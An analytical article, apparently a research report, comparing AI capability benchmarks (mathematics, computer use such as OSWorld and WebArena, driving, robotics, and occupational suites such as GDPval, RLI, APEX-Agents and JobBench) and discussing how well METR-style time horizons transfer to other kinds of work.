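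The psychologist and AI critic Gary Marcus objected that OpenAI had not disclosed which problems it failed to solve. In *Two critical updates re*, he writes that a mathematician at Anthropic reproduced about half of the results within 24 hours using Claude Fable, a model already on sale. Marcus suspects that OpenAI's main advance may have been finding problems that suit this kind of search. Consistent with that, both Claude Fable models scored zero on the fixed list of 68 problems. But GPT-6 Astra solved two problems on the same list, which shows that problem selection does not fully explain the advance.

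### Jobs that use mathematics

Strong results in mathematics do not reliably predict how well a model does applied work. OpenAI's announcement includes scores for five recent models on Tier 4, on the command-line tasks of Terminal-Bench 4.0, and on AutomationBench, which the company lists under professional work:

| Model | FrontierMath Tier 4 | Terminal-Bench 4.0 | AutomationBench |
|---|---|---|---|
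| GPT-6 Astra | 97.6% | 57.9% | 41.4% |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 87.8% | 55.8% | 31.4% |
| Claude Fable 5 | 87.8% | 44.5% | 17.4% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 83.0% | 37.3% | 18.1% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 73.2% | 52.6% | 26.9% |

Scores cannot be compared across columns, because a benchmark's difficulty is arbitrary, but the order of the models within each column is informative. Claude Opus 5 ranks last of the five in mathematics and third on both other tests. The two Claude Fable models have the same mathematics score, but the newer one scores 14 points higher on AutomationBench. GPT-6 Astra leads every column, so general ability has some effect, but the model scored only 41% on OpenAI's internal data science tasks, the item in the announcement closest to a job that uses mathematics.

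The main reason is probably that much of the work in a job is deciding what to ask, stating it precisely and making sure it has an answer, and a benchmark problem comes with all of this done. Adamczewski and Bloom stress that their benchmark measures the ability to solve problems, not find them, and they quote a mathematician who finds it harder to discover the right lemmas than to prove them. Marcus cites the mathematician Terence Tao, who draws a similar distinction between solving open problems and building theory. Holmes and Schmitt conjecture that models have a large stock of standard techniques but may be less able to invent new ones.

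Applied work also includes tasks that are not mathematical. Suppose a data scientist spends 40 hours on a forecast for a client: 10 agreeing on what to predict, 14 collecting and cleaning the data, 8 on well-defined mathematics and programming, and 8 explaining the result. A model that did the mathematics and programming instantly and perfectly would save a fifth of the time. Extending the mathematical tasks it can complete from a day's work to a year's would save nothing more, because any further saving depends on how well it does the other three parts.

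## Computer use, driving and robotics

Much of a data scientist's other work, such as collecting records from a company's systems or preparing slides, happens in programs built for people with a screen and a mouse. METR estimated that in early 2025 agents' time horizon for using such programs was 40 to 100 times shorter than for software and reasoning tasks. Given a time horizon of about 100 minutes on METR's own suite, that works out to about 1 to 2.5 minutes.

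### Clicks that take people seconds

*OSWorld* (Xie, Zhang and colleagues, 2024), one of the two benchmarks behind this estimate, gave agents 369 tasks on a Linux computer, such as centring a document's title, dimming a photograph or extracting the subtitles from a video. About a quarter of the tasks involve several applications, and 30 are impossible, which the agent should report. A program checks the final state of the computer. Computer science students who had never seen the tasks or used the software took a median of 112 seconds and succeeded on 72% of the tasks. The best agent succeeded on 12%.

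An agent that works from screenshots must give the exact pixel coordinates of each click. Language models have learned to write code precisely, but the agents of 2024 were poor at locating buttons in an image. Xie and colleagues sampled 550 failed attempts and found inaccurate clicks in more than 75% of them. The agents often described a correct plan in their code comments, then missed the target. A missed click could also open a pop-up or an unrelated program, and many agents kept clicking without recovering until they reached the 15-step limit. The researchers suggested that models had little chance to learn these skills because the internet has few detailed records of people operating software.

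Agents did much better when they could type commands. With a screenshot and a text description of the screen, GPT-4o completed 42% of the operating-system tasks but only 6% of the office tasks. The students completed 70% to 75% of the tasks in each group.

Even on OSWorld, inaccurate clicks explained only part of the models' failures. GPT-4V, a version of GPT-4 that accepts images, completed 5.3% of the tasks from screenshots alone and 12.2% when it also received the accessibility tree, a text list of the elements on the screen with their positions. The tree should have removed much of the need to judge positions by eye, but adding it closed only about a tenth of the gap between GPT-4V and the students.

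*WebArena* (Zhou, Xu and colleagues, 2023) tests agents on working copies of a shop, a discussion forum, a site for software projects and a system for managing an online store. Its 812 tasks include finding out when the user last bought shampoo and deleting a particular person's reviews. The agents read each page as text, with every button and link numbered, and clicked by giving a number, so they did not have to locate anything in an image. The best agent, based on GPT-4, still completed only 14% of the tasks, compared with 78% for five computer science graduate students.

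The agents failed because they gave up too early, overlooked details or did not explore. When the instructions told GPT-4 to stop if a task was impossible, it wrongly gave up on 55% of the feasible tasks. When asked for the best-selling product of 2022, it took the answer from a list of recent purchases on the home page instead of generating a sales report. In another run, it kept typing the same search, although the page showed that the search box already contained it. METR accepted that poor mouse control might not explain the results on WebArena.

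The human times for WebArena are uncertain too. Zhou and colleagues report an average of 110 seconds, but Xie and colleagues timed people on 100 of the same tasks and found a median of 35 seconds. The two figures may be compatible, since a few very slow attempts usually raise the mean above the median. Still, a threefold difference in human time is 1.6 doublings, which is wider than METR's entire range of 40 to 100.

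The OSWorld paper allows a rough check of the length slope (β) of 0.6 that METR assumed for both benchmarks, since it reports GPT-4V's success on three groups of tasks:

| Human time | GPT-4V | Students |
|---|---|---|
| Under 1 minute | 16.8% | 84.9% |
| 1 to 3 minutes | 13.1% | 81.1% |
| Over 3 minutes | 4.6% | 49.6% |

If typical tasks in the shortest and longest groups take 40 seconds and six minutes, β is about 0.45. Longer tasks were therefore harder for the agent, as a time horizon requires, though scores this low are a weak basis for an estimate. The students' results also show a problem with METR's correction for failed human attempts, which multiplied every task's length by 1.38. Calculated separately, the correction would be 1.18 for the shortest group and 2.02 for the longest. This would widen the gap between their lengths by about 0.8 doublings and make AI progress on OSWorld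 look somewhat faster.

### Computer use since 2025

In spring 2025 the best system on OSWorld scored 42.5%, and Epoch AI expected the top score to exceed 85% by the end of the year. Progress was a little slower. *OSWorld 2.0*, published in June 2026, reports that Claude Opus 4.8 scored 83.5% on OSWorld-Verified, a later edition of the benchmark. That is above the students' 72% and leaves little room for better agents to score higher.

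The new benchmark has 108 tasks, which take people a median of about 1.6 hours. In one, the agent has to submit an expense claim. It must read the company's guidelines, find receipts in an email account and charges in a bank account, get personal details from an earlier report, and react to a new email that arrives while it is working. A simulated user can answer questions. The scoring checks the final state against an average of 27 checkpoints per task.

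Claude Opus 4.8 did best, completing 20.6% of the tasks in full and passing 54.8% of checkpoints on average. Agents lost track of instructions, missed information that arrived during the task, guessed instead of asking the user, and did not check their work. In a purchase-order task, for example, they kept following an early rule after a new message had replaced it. Clicking errors were no longer the main cause of failure. These failures resemble those on WebArena more than those on the original OSWorld. Every model spent less than 7% of its effort recovering from and repairing mistakes.

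Some difficulties with perception remain. One booking website shows a pop-up that moves continuously. The agent takes a screenshot, works out where the close button is and clicks there, but by then the pop-up has moved. A person closes it without thinking. Tasks like this help explain why human difficulty is an imperfect guide to agent difficulty on OSWorld 2.0. The researchers called a task hard for agents if five models had an average partial score below 0.3:

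| Difficulty for people | Estimated human time | Share hard for agents |
|---|---|---|
| Hard | Over 2 hours | 76.3% |
| Medium | 30 minutes to 2 hours | 57.4% |
| Easy | Under 30 minutes | 44.4% |

Agents tended to do worse on tasks that take people longer, as a time horizon requires, but 44.4% of the easy tasks were hard for agents and only 11.1% were easy for them. The researchers concluded that trends in time horizon on software tasks transfer only partly to computer use. But their evidence on easy tasks is thin. The percentages fit a split of nine easy, 61 medium and 38 hard tasks, so the 44.4% would be four tasks. The human times are also annotators' estimates of how long a skilled user would take.

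Models fully completed a smaller share of longer tasks. GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 completed 20% to 24% of tasks under 45 minutes, and no model in the comparison completed any task over 163 minutes.

Developers have since reported much higher scores, but most of the headline figures include partial credit. Epoch AI explains that full completion requires an agent to pass every checkpoint in a task, whereas the partial score averages the share of checkpoints passed in each task. An agent that passed three-quarters of the checkpoints in every task would score 75% for partial credit and zero for full completion. Except for the first row, the figures below come from a leaderboard run by Steel, which lists scores reported by developers.

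| System | Full completion | Partial score | Test conditions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 20.6% | 54.8% | Run by the benchmark's developers |
| Simular Sai | 28.25% | 73.0% | Run by Simular, which helped to develop the benchmark |
| GPT-6 Astra | – | 72.6% | Offline subset of the August 2026 release |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 41.7% | 77.9% | August 2026 release, with modified tasks and grading |

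The rows are not comparable with one another, and none of the partial scores can be compared with the 20.6%. OpenAI also reports that, in a simulation of response times, GPT-6 Astra took roughly 40 minutes per task and GPT-5.6 Sol took 75. Speed therefore does not seem to be the main obstacle on this kind of work.

The full-completion scores give a rough estimate of whether the gap in level has closed. The table uses METR's method for overall scores, with β set to 0.6. For the original OSWorld, the estimates assume typical task lengths of 40 seconds, two minutes and six minutes for the three groups, each multiplied by METR's factor of 1.38. For OSWorld 2.0, they assume a spread of task lengths that matches the benchmark's median and has 70% of tasks taking people more than an hour.

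| System and score | Computer-use horizon | Best horizon on METR suite | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best in spring 2025, 42.5% on OSWorld | 2 minutes | About 100 minutes | About 50-fold |
| Claude Opus 4.8, 20.6% on OSWorld 2.0 | 17 minutes | At least 16 hours | At least 55-fold |
| Claude Fable 5.1, 41.7% on modified OSWorld 2.0 | 1 hour | At least 16 hours | At least 15-fold |

Claude Opus 4.8's score on OSWorld-Verified gives a similar horizon, about 22 minutes, if the tasks have the same lengths as in the original OSWorld. But the model's horizon on OSWorld 2.0 is shorter than most of that benchmark's tasks, so the estimate depends on extrapolating the curve to short tasks, which the benchmark hardly contains. The curve seems to overestimate success on those tasks. When fitted to Claude Opus 4.7's overall score, it predicts success on about a third of 30-minute tasks, a higher success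 rate than the model achieved on tasks under 45 minutes.

Computer use probably still lags behind METR's suite. Even the most favourable score leaves it at least four doublings behind the suite's best horizon, which is only a lower bound. Part of the gap may come from scoring, since an agent that misses one of 27 checkpoints fails the whole task.

The growth rate for computer use looks much more like software's. The rise from two minutes to about 20 in roughly 14 months implies a doubling time of a little over four months, and including Claude Fable 5.1's score would shorten it to between three and four. These estimates combine two benchmarks with different human baselines, but they agree with METR's 2025 finding that computer use was improving about as fast as software from a much lower level. At four months per doubling, a 15- to 55-fold gap puts computer use about 16 to 23 months behind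 software.

### Driving

For driving, METR used real-world data from Tesla FSD Tracker, a website that combines surveys with data from two independent apps. The site records how far cars travel between disengagements, when the driver takes back control from Full Self-Driving, Tesla's driver-assistance software. METR left out software versions with few recorded miles, gave city and highway driving equal weight, and converted distance to time at 30 miles an hour in cities and 60 on highways.

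Suppose that a version averages 100 miles between disengagements. Fifty city miles take 100 minutes and fifty highway miles take 50, so the average time between disengagements, k, is 150 minutes. If disengagements happen at a constant rate, the chance of driving for t minutes without one is:

P = e^(−t/k)

When P is one half, the horizon is k · ln 2, or 104 minutes here, as mentioned earlier for supervised work. The assumed speeds hardly affect METR's doubling time of about 20 months, because they change every version's horizon by about the same factor.

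However, a disengagement is a poor substitute for a failed task. Drivers can take over out of caution when the software would have handled the situation. METR also suspected that people use the software mainly in conditions they know it can handle, which would make the estimated horizon too long. If owners became more confident and tried it on harder roads, newer versions would look worse than they are and the estimated growth rate would be too low.

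A driverless car also needs far more than a 50% chance of finishing a trip without help. At 99% reliability, the version in the example could drive for only 1.5 minutes. If the failure rate is constant, the 50% and 99% horizons double in the same time, so requiring higher reliability shortens the horizon but doesn't change its growth rate.

METR considered the missing data on Waymo, which operates driverless taxis, a bigger problem. It thought Waymo was probably far ahead of Tesla, but Waymo does not publish the figures needed to calculate a horizon. Since 2017, Waymo has claimed thousands of miles between interventions, which METR found hard to interpret. If the claim is taken literally, 2,000 miles at 30 miles an hour is 67 hours, which implies a horizon of about 46 hours. That is longer than any horizon METR has measured in software, and Waymo would have reached it in 2017, two years before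 GPT-2 appeared.

The 20-month doubling time therefore describes one company's product, not the best driving systems. It is reasonable evidence that progress in a physical domain can be much slower than in software, but it does not show that driving started from a lower level. AI driving systems may instead have reached long horizons early and then needed many years to become reliable enough for paid work.

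### Robots

METR's only robotics benchmark was RLBench, which tests robot arms on manipulation tasks. METR used the length of the demonstrations supplied with 18 of the tasks as human completion time and took scores from a public leaderboard. Its summary of findings gives neither a level nor a doubling time for robotics. METR still wanted task-level results for RLBench, without which it could not test whether longer tasks are harder for robots. The length of a demonstration may also reflect how fast the arm moves rather than how long a person would take by hand.

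Kwa's January 2026 note for METR gives Claude Sonnet 4.5 a horizon of about two minutes for making coffee in the real world. The figure appears in a single line, as an example of how much horizons differ between domains, with no description of the equipment, the number of attempts or the human times. Claude Sonnet 4.5's software horizon was around two to three hours at the time, so the coffee figure would imply a 60- to 90-fold gap, similar to the one in computer use. The figure is an illustration and cannot support a trend.

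Robotics research moved quickly later in 2026. *Envisioning Agentic Robotics* (2026), a survey by the group Grid Robotics, collects published results for general-purpose models that control robots. Most of the results come from recent preprints, and the group has not reproduced them. On RoboDojo, a set of simulated tasks, GPT-6 Astra succeeded 22.5% of the time without robot-specific training, more than any of 40 policies trained to control robots. That comparison somewhat favors GPT-6 Astra, which received written task recipes that the trained policies did not. A model from the previous generation managed 0.9% with the same controls. On broader simulated benchmarks, GPT-6 Astra's success rates were 19% and 23%, and it solved none of 11 tasks that involved moving around.

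These scores cannot be converted into time horizons, because the survey does not report success by human completion time. Still, the jump on RoboDojo suggests that progress in robotics may be uneven. If most tasks depend on the same ability, such as judging where an object is, a model that acquires it can improve on all of them at once. A doubling time estimated from a few years of such data would depend heavily on whether the period included a jump.

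The time horizon is also less informative for physical work because METR's method counts a task as complete however long the agent takes. This rarely matters in software, where agents are usually faster than people. But in one test with a real robot arm, AI agents needed about 30 minutes for tasks that take a person 20 seconds. A success would count as completing a 20-second task, even though the robot was about 90 times slower than a person.

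Many simulations hide the delay by pausing the world while the model decides what to do. When researchers let the world keep moving on difficult simulated routes, collisions rose 12-fold and the rate of safe success fell from 19.8% to 0.7%. On another benchmark, GPT-6 Astra solved 23 of 54 tasks with pauses and 17 without. The moving pop-up in OSWorld 2.0 is a mild version of the same problem. The survey recommends measuring the length of a robot's task by the time a skilled person needs, as METR does, and reporting the robot's own time and any human help separately.

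An agent's time horizon on software tasks is therefore a poor guide to how well it does work that needs perception and action. Agents' horizons on computer use are much shorter, and a robot may complete a task too slowly to be useful. The growth rate of software horizons is a better guide for computer use, because the general training that improves agents' coding can also improve their computer use. For physical work, the only measured doubling time is Tesla's, which is about five times longer than the four months METR found for software in early 2025. No direct evidence supports forecasts that apply the software rate to factories, hospitals or roads.

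## Test suites built from occupations and paid projects

Some researchers test agents directly on samples of other paid work instead of extrapolating from software. Since September 2025 they have published GDPval, the Remote Labor Index (RLI), APEX-Agents and JobBench, all limited to work done on a computer. The results seem contradictory because OpenAI's GPT-5.2 matched or beat professionals on 71% of GDPval tasks but completed only 2.5% of RLI projects to a professional standard.

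### Where the tasks come from

OpenAI used economic statistics to choose the work in *GDPval* (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, 2025). It took the nine sectors that each produce more than 5% of US GDP and picked about five occupations in each, those with the highest total pay among mostly digital occupations. GPT-4o labeled every O*NET task as digital or not, and an occupation counted as digital if at least 60% of its tasks were, weighted by importance and frequency. Workers in the 44 chosen occupations earn about $3 trillion a year in total. Professionals with an average of 14 years' experience wrote 30 tasks for each occupation, based on their own work, and OpenAI published 220 of the 1,320. In one, an account manager at a medical equipment manufacturer has to prepare a quote from a price list.

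The Center for AI Safety, a research organisation, and Scale AI, which supplies data to AI companies, built the *Remote Labor Index* (RLI) from work that people had already sold. Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues (2025) started from the 64 categories of work on Upwork, a website where clients hire freelancers. They excluded categories that involve physical labour, take time to show results (such as improving a website's search ranking) or produce something that reviewers cannot inspect in a web browser (such as back-end programming). In the remaining 43 categories, they bought past projects from freelancers for an average of $41 each, including the client's brief, the input files and the finished work. They collected 550 projects and kept 240, in 23 categories, including some from outside Upwork. One client wanted an engagement ring redesigned with a different stone, and another wanted a 60-second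 animated advertisement for a tree-care company.

*APEX-Agents* (Vidgen, Mann and colleagues, 2026) covers investment banking, management consulting and corporate law. Mercor, a company that recruits experts for AI developers, had teams of professionals act out 33 client projects for five to ten days each. One expert played the client while the others took roles such as partner or analyst, exchanged emails and made slides and spreadsheets. The projects produced an average of 166 files each. Experts then wrote 480 tasks that an agent can do only by using those files, such as calculating a company's price-to-earnings ratio from a valuation model and its annual accounts.

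Li, Feng and colleagues (2026) objected to choosing tasks for their economic value. For *JobBench*, they used WORKBank, a survey in which more than 1,500 US workers rated how much they would like AI to take over each of their duties. They selected 35 occupations with an average rating above 3 out of 5, favouring those with high total wages. Experts recruited online drafted 130 tasks with AI assistance, half of them for an easier set. This approach leads to different tasks even within a single occupation. GDPval's task for reporters is to edit a story from a prepared packet of sources, while JobBench has the agent compare several years of water-quality data with official guidance, because reporters most want to delegate fact-checking.

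Each suite therefore represents a different population of work, and none is a sample of all remote work. The populations are the digital work of large, well-paid occupations, the projects clients give to freelancers, the analytical work of three elite professions, and the duties workers would like to hand over.

Later revision and filtering also made two of the suites less representative of their populations. Mercor's experts tried draft tasks on leading agents and revised them in response, which probably lowers agents' scores. Brand and Burnham (2026), in their Epoch AI review *What do “economic value” benchmarks tell us?*, consider it unclear how much this made the tasks differ from actual work. Li and colleagues ran several agents on each draft task and kept it only if the agents together satisfied more than 90% of the grading rubric. This guards against faulty rubrics but also removes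 tasks that are beyond every current agent, so it probably raises scores.

### Grading and scores

In GDPval, professionals from the relevant occupation compare an agent's output with a human expert's without being told which is which, though Grok's outputs sometimes included its name. Each comparison takes more than an hour on average. In RLI, three reviewers compare the agent's work with the freelancer's and decide by majority vote whether a reasonable client would accept the agent's version as the commissioned work.

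APEX-Agents and JobBench use language models as judges. APEX-Agents averages about four criteria per task, and the agent must meet all of them. The APEX-Agents judge agreed with human experts on 98.5% of 747 labels. JobBench has about 36 criteria per task, grouped into chains of reasoning, and an agent earns a chain's points only if it meets every criterion in the chain. A JobBench score is the average share of points earned, whereas the other three suites report the share of tasks completed to some standard.

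| Suite | Typical human time | Best score at release | Later best score | GPT-5.2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GDPval | 5 hours (median, public tasks) | 47.6% (Claude Opus 4.1) | 83.0% (GPT-5.4) | 71% |
| RLI | 11.5 hours (median) | 2.5% (Manus) | 15.8% (Claude Fable 5) | 2.5% |
| APEX-Agents | 1.4 hours (mean of 96 timed tasks) | 24.0% (Gemini 3 Flash) | 30% (Claude Opus 4.6) | 23.0% |
| JobBench, main set | – | 45.9% (Claude Opus 4.7) | – | 34.3% |

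Li and colleagues give the later GDPval score, which OpenAI reported itself. The APEX-Agents score is from Brand and Burnham's February 2026 review. More recent tests of APEX-Agents exist, but *Is Bash All You Need?* (2026) warns that its results are not comparable with the public leaderboard, which uses higher reasoning settings and a newer version of the software.

The human times are less precise than they look. Patwardhan and colleagues give two averages for the same 220 public tasks, 6.7 and 9.5 hours, without reconciling them. Vidgen and colleagues report that experts overestimated the time for APEX-Agents tasks by 33%, but that figure compares the estimate for all 480 tasks with the measured time for only 96 of them. For those 96 tasks, the estimate was 1.70 hours and the measured time was 1.37 hours, an overestimate of 24%.

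RLI's best score was under 5% when Brand and Burnham reviewed it. The Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* reports that by July 2026, Claude Opus 4.8 had reached 8.3% and Claude Fable 5 15.8% (38 of the 240 projects). The Decoder's *AI agents can now complete 16 percent of freelance jobs* gives 16.1% for Claude Fable 5. That figure doesn't correspond to a whole number of projects out of 240, so it probably came from an incomplete count.

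Better testing conditions account for part of this rise. In the first RLI tests, agents had one hour per project and little of the software the work requires. In 2026 they had up to 24 hours, more than 30 professional applications and a second agent that criticised each draft until it accepted one or the budget ran out. The budget was $50 per project, or $150 for Claude Fable 5. The Center for AI Safety has not published results for an older model under the new conditions, so it is not known how much of the improvement came from the models.

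The Center also tried to replace its human reviewers with an AI judge, which it adjusted to match human decisions on earlier models and then applied to two new ones. The judge gave GPT-5.5 a score of 17.9%, against 6.3% from human reviewers, and Claude Opus 4.8 a score of 18.8%, against 8.3%. It ranked the models correctly but exaggerated their progress, more than doubling both scores. In one architecture project, GPT-5.5 had submitted an attractive picture from an image generator alongside a crude 3D model, which a reviewer can catch only by opening the 3D model in the right program. AI judges are probably safer to use on APEX-Agents, where most answers are short and factual.

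### Why GDPval and RLI disagree

In 2025, GPT-5 had a win rate of 39% on GDPval but completed only 1.7% of RLI projects, so its odds of success were about 37 times lower on RLI. Project length accounts for only a small part of this gap. RLI projects take people an average of 29 hours, compared with about seven for GDPval tasks, which is roughly two doublings. If the odds fell by a factor of 1.8 per doubling, as they do on the METR suite, GPT-5 would have completed about 16% of RLI projects.

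The Remote Labor Index (RLI) contains a lot of design, video, audio and 3D modelling because reviewers have to be able to judge each project by looking at it or listening to it. In about 400 evaluations, Mazeika and colleagues found that 46% of the agents' deliverables were of poor quality, 36% were incomplete and 18% included corrupted files. Some videos lasted eight seconds instead of eight minutes. Agents also lacked suitable tools, because programs such as Photoshop do not run on the Linux computers they used.

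GDPval tasks also require files, but mostly documents, spreadsheets and slides. Producing a file is not itself the obstacle. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI says top AI models are reaching expert territory* (2025), Claude Opus 4.1 had win rates of 45% on spreadsheets and 48% on presentations but only 14% on plain text. Patwardhan and colleagues caution that different occupations produce different formats, so these rates are not directly comparable. The harder requirement in RLI is probably that agents must judge their own work by looking or listening. The few projects that agents completed in 2025 included separating vocals from a backing track, making logos, writing reports and programming interactive charts.

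The focus on visual work makes RLI less representative of remote work in general. Back-end programming is common and suits agents well, but Mazeika and colleagues left it out because reviewers cannot judge it visually. RLI therefore probably understates what agents could do across all remote jobs, though it tests creative freelance work better than any other suite.

Both suites give the agent everything it needs in one request. This makes both scores higher than they would be in an ordinary workplace, but it cannot explain the difference between the suites. Patwardhan and colleagues tested the effect by cutting GDPval's prompts to 42% of their original length, removing details such as where to find particular data. GPT-5 did worse because it struggled to work out the missing context.

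Agents in APEX-Agents have to search through irrelevant files, duplicates and unfinished work. This may help explain why GPT-5.2 scored only 23% on APEX-Agents, whose tasks take people under an hour and a half, but 71% on GDPval's much longer tasks. APEX-Agents' all-or-nothing grading and deliberately difficult tasks probably matter too. Agents were also inconsistent, and although GPT-5.2 succeeded at least once in eight attempts on 40% of tasks, no model succeeded all eight times on more than 13.4%.

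**Preference or acceptance.** RLI requires the client to accept the work, whereas GDPval requires a grader to prefer it. Acceptance can be easier to achieve, because work can lose a comparison and still be usable. Other experts reviewed the GDPval tasks that GPT-5 had lost and rated about 29% of its outputs as bad or catastrophic. The most common verdict was "acceptable but subpar", and in 23% of cases the second expert thought GPT-5's work was better. If 71% of the losing outputs were usable, GPT-5 produced usable work on about 82% of the tasks, more than twice its win rate. Grading GDPval by acceptance would therefore have widened the gap with RLI.

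Disagreement among graders moves win rates toward 50%. GDPval's expert graders agreed with one another 71% of the time. If the disagreements are errors and ties are ignored, each grader is right about 82% of the time. A model whose work was always better than the human expert's would then win only about 82% of comparisons, and one whose work was always worse would still win about 18%. On these assumptions, GPT-5.4's 83% is already about the maximum, so the test could not show that a later model was better. Graders may also disagree because their tastes differ, in which case there is no correct verdict.

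RLI's reviewers agreed 94.4% of the time, but two reviewers who each accepted a random 3% of projects would agree 94% of the time. The agreement rate will be more informative once agents succeed more often, although Mazeika and colleagues expect it to fall as the agents' work becomes more complex.

**Choice of occupations.** GDPval's occupations are common in large organisations, where much of the work involves analysing information and writing it up. Its results vary greatly between sectors, and the strongest models are close to parity in government, retail and wholesale trade. Freelance projects are one-off commissions, often for something the client cannot make. This difference in the type of work overlaps with the difference in media, and together they probably explain most of the gap, although no study has measured their separate effects.

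How a suite weights its tasks also affects how well its score represents a wider population of work. GDPval's public set has five tasks per occupation, so a small occupation counts as much as a large one. *Joules-to-GDP* (2026) instead weights each sector by its share of GDP and divides that weight among the sector's occupations by employment, which gives sales and management the largest weights. RLI counts every project equally. The best agent in 2025 scored 2.5% by number of projects but only 1.2% by value, having completed projects worth $1,720 out of $143,991.

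### What all four suites leave out

Suites limited to work that ends in a digital file leave out much of what people do in the same jobs. GDPval's 60% rule eliminates most manual occupations, and in the remaining occupations the suite samples only tasks that produce a file. Patwardhan and colleagues also exclude tasks that need extensive tacit knowledge, personal information, proprietary software or communication between people. RLI leaves out tutoring because it requires contact with the client, and project management because it requires a team.

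In Mercor's own survey, 227 bankers, consultants and lawyers spent 47% of their working time on core activities such as research, financial modelling and drafting contracts. Meetings and other communication took 28%, administration 11% and learning 9%. The core activities include some contact with customers and, for consultants, reviewing the work of junior staff. Even a perfect APEX-Agents score would therefore cover less than half of working time in three professions chosen for their analytical work.

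An agent in any of these suites receives one request, works alone and submits one result. Vidgen and colleagues tell agents that they cannot ask for clarification. A lawyer who has worked with a client for ten years knows which risks that client will accept, and a manager learns over months which employee needs closer supervision. No task tests whether an agent could build up such knowledge or would be trusted to act on it.

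Some tasks leave out the final steps of the work. Hua and colleagues examined a GDPval task in which the agent acts as a federal grant manager. In a real office, someone would also have to sign off the document and archive it. The researchers do not count this as a flaw in GDPval, whose developers never claimed to test those steps, but the score is not evidence that an agent could manage grants.

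### What the suites add to a software horizon

These suites provide direct evidence of how well AI performs outside software, and its performance varies so much between kinds of work that no single adjustment to a software horizon would fit. They provide less evidence about growth, but they allow a rough comparison. If an agent has METR's average length slope and its horizon doubles every 89 days, its odds of success on tasks of a fixed length rise about fivefold in eight months. At the long-run doubling time of 196 days, they rise about twofold.

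On RLI, the best agent's odds of success rose 7.3-fold in about eight months. On GDPval, they rose 5.4-fold between Claude Opus 4.1 and GPT-5.4, which came out seven months apart. Both gains were at least as fast as METR's recent trend, although changes in RLI's testing conditions inflate its figure. JobBench gives a cleaner comparison because Li and colleagues ran successive Claude models in the same tool, Claude Code. The odds there rose 1.8-fold in the five months between Claude Opus 4.5 and Claude Opus 4.7, compared with 2.7-fold at METR's recent rate and 1.6-fold at its long-run rate. JobBench scores include partial credit, though, so they only approximate success rates.

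A high score also saves less labour than it suggests, because someone has to check the work. Patwardhan and colleagues model a professional who tries the AI system once, reviews the result and redoes the task if it is not good enough:

T = M + R + (1 − w) · H

Here M is the time the model takes, R the review time, H the time the professional takes to do the task alone, and w the model's win rate. On the public tasks, H averaged 404 minutes and R 109. GPT-5 was 90 times faster than the experts, so M was about 4.5 minutes. With w at 39%, the professional would finish in an expected 360 minutes, only 1.12 times faster than without AI. If w rose to 83% and nothing else changed, the professional would work 2.2 times faster. Even at 100%, the professional would work only 3.6 times faster, because the review would still take almost two hours. The calculation ignores the cost of rare catastrophic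 mistakes. The result is consistent with Brand and Burnham's expectation that models that saturated these suites would shift professionals towards delegating and checking work rather than replace them.

Researchers cannot derive a reliable time horizon from most of these suites. RLI has a wide range of project lengths, but the Center for AI Safety found that success rates were flat or slightly higher on projects that took people longer. Every model fails at some short jobs, such as transcribing music, while agents finish in minutes some digital art that takes a person hours. Because success depends so little on project length, a time horizon for RLI would be meaningless.

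The tasks in APEX-Agents are too similar in length, with average estimates ranging only from 1.4 hours in banking to 2.4 hours in law. JobBench's published statistics include no human completion times.

Human times also mean different things in different suites, so pooling the tasks would not solve the problem. RLI's average project cost $633 for 29 hours of work, or about $22 an hour, while GDPval values its public tasks at about $42 an hour. The two sets of times come from people in different labour markets, who may work at different speeds.

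GDPval comes closest to supporting a time-horizon estimate, since tasks in its public set take between half an hour and 100 hours and models win less often on the longer ones. But half of those tasks take between about 2.4 and 10 hours, and experts reported the times themselves. A 50% win rate on GDPval means that a model's work is as good as an expert's, whereas 50% on METR's suite means that an agent completes half the tasks. The task length at which a model's win rate falls to 50% would therefore not be comparable with METR's horizon.

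## Success rates on long and short office tasks

MIT FutureTech, a research group at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, and Anthropic have each plotted AI success rates against the time tasks take people, for a wider range of ordinary work than GDPval or JobBench covers. MIT FutureTech asked workers to rate AI answers to thousands of O*NET tasks, while Anthropic analysed how people use its Claude models. In both sets of data, success falls only slowly as tasks take people longer. The resulting 50% time horizons are long, but they change enormously with small changes in the data or the grading.

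### Workers' ratings of AI answers

*Crashing Waves vs. Rising Tides* (Mertens, Kuzee and colleagues, 2026) starts with the 18,786 tasks in O*NET. GPT-4 picked out the 11,768 that a person could do at least 10% faster with a text-only language model. GPT-5 then wrote examples of these tasks, each about 150 words long and containing all the information needed to answer in text. One five-minute example is to split a restaurant bill three ways, with a happy-hour discount and separate tax rates for food and alcohol. One week-long example is to create a nine-month training programme for future managers at a manufacturing firm.

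Each example went to five of 41 models released between June 2023 and August 2025, and each model answered once in at most 700 words. The graders were US workers recruited online who had at least six months' experience in the occupation. They confirmed that the example was realistic, rated the five answers without being told that AI had written them, and estimated how long the task would take a person.

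The rating scale runs from 1 to 9 and reflects how a manager would see the answer. A 7 means the answer needs no edits to be "minimally sufficient", an 8 means average quality and a 9 superior quality. Mertens and colleagues count 7 or more as success. They discarded and replaced about 43% of the data they first collected because of failed attention checks, implausible time estimates and similar problems.

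The researchers published a first version in March 2026 and a much larger one in July:

| | March 2026 | July 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| O*NET tasks | Over 3,000 | 6,648 |
| Worker ratings | Over 17,000 | 60,845 |
| Drop in log-odds when a task takes ten times as long | 0.31 | 0.27 |
| Leading models, second quarter of 2024 | 50% success on tasks of 3 to 4 hours | 60% success on tasks of about 1.5 hours |
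| Leading models, third quarter of 2025 | 65% on the same tasks | Over 70% on the same tasks |
| Doubling time of the time horizon | 3.8 months | 2.7 months |
| Projected success on most text-based tasks | 80–95% by 2029 | 88–97% by 2030 |

With T as the human time in minutes, the July curve for all models together is:

log-odds of success = 1.02 − 0.27 · log₁₀ T

Murray reports in *How will AI automation hit*, a summary published by MIT's business school, that success falls by only six to seven percentage points when tasks take ten times as long. On METR's scale, which uses doublings of human time, the length slope (β) is about 0.08, far below the METR suite's average of 0.6 and METR's 0.25 threshold for including a benchmark. The table compares the office curve with that of an agent with METR's average slope and an eight-hour horizon.

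| Human time | Office tasks, all models | Agent with β = 0.6 and an eight-hour horizon |
|---|---|---|
| 10 minutes | 68% | 97% |
| 1 hour | 63% | 86% |
| 8 hours | 57% | 50% |
| 40 hours | 53% | 20% |

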